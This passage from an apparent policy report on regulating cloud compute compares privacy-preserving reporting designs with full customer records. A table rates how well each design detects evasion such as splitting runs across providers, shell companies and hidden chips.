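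Intrusive rules can reduce what a regulator sees. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) lists visibility into Chinese technology companies' activities as one benefit of leaving their cloud access unregulated. Heim and Egan expect rules that seriously affect privacy to make American providers less attractive. If customers leave for that reason, a regulator that asks for more data could end up counting less of the world's compute.

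### Comparing the designs

The first row of the table shows how well a regulator would probably detect evasion if it had every domestic provider's full records, including names, payments, logins, bills and hardware readings. The other rows compare each design with that baseline. "Weaker" and "lost" mark failures that data minimization causes. "Same" in the last two columns means that full records would miss the evasion too.

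| Design | Splitting among providers | Shell companies | Disguised work | False in-house records | Foreign or hidden chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full named records | Caught | Sometimes caught | Sometimes caught | Missed | Missed |
| Threshold reports or verdicts from each provider alone | Lost | Weaker | Same | Same | Same |
| Verdicts from an auditor who sees every provider's records | Same | Same | Same | Better | Same |
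| Pseudonymous reports with a new code each time | Lost | Weaker | Same | Same | Same |
| Pseudonymous entries with a shared code and a low floor | Slightly weaker | Weaker | Same | Same | Same |
| Noisy national totals | Lost | Lost | Lost | Same | Same |
| Remote attestation alone | Lost | Weaker | Weaker | Better | Same |
| Zero-knowledge proof of total usage | Weaker | Weaker | Same | Same | Same |
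| Short retention periods | Weaker | Weaker | Weaker | Same | Same |
| Logged and approved searches | Same, but slower | Same, but slower | Same, but slower | Same | Same |

The ratings for disguised work assume that providers keep their hardware readings long enough to check a suspicious customer. Attestation is weaker against disguised work because confidential computing hides many of those readings, but it is stronger on in-house records because the chip signs the evidence. A zero-knowledge proof is weaker against splitting a run across providers because the developer can leave a provider out of the compute total.

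Most of the serious losses are in the first column. A shared code with a low floor fixes most of them, but it requires a short entry on each fairly large customer. The losses from shell companies are harder to fix. A regulator worried mainly about shell companies could have providers keep ownership and payment evidence for five years on customers above the floor, while letting them delete it much sooner for everyone else.
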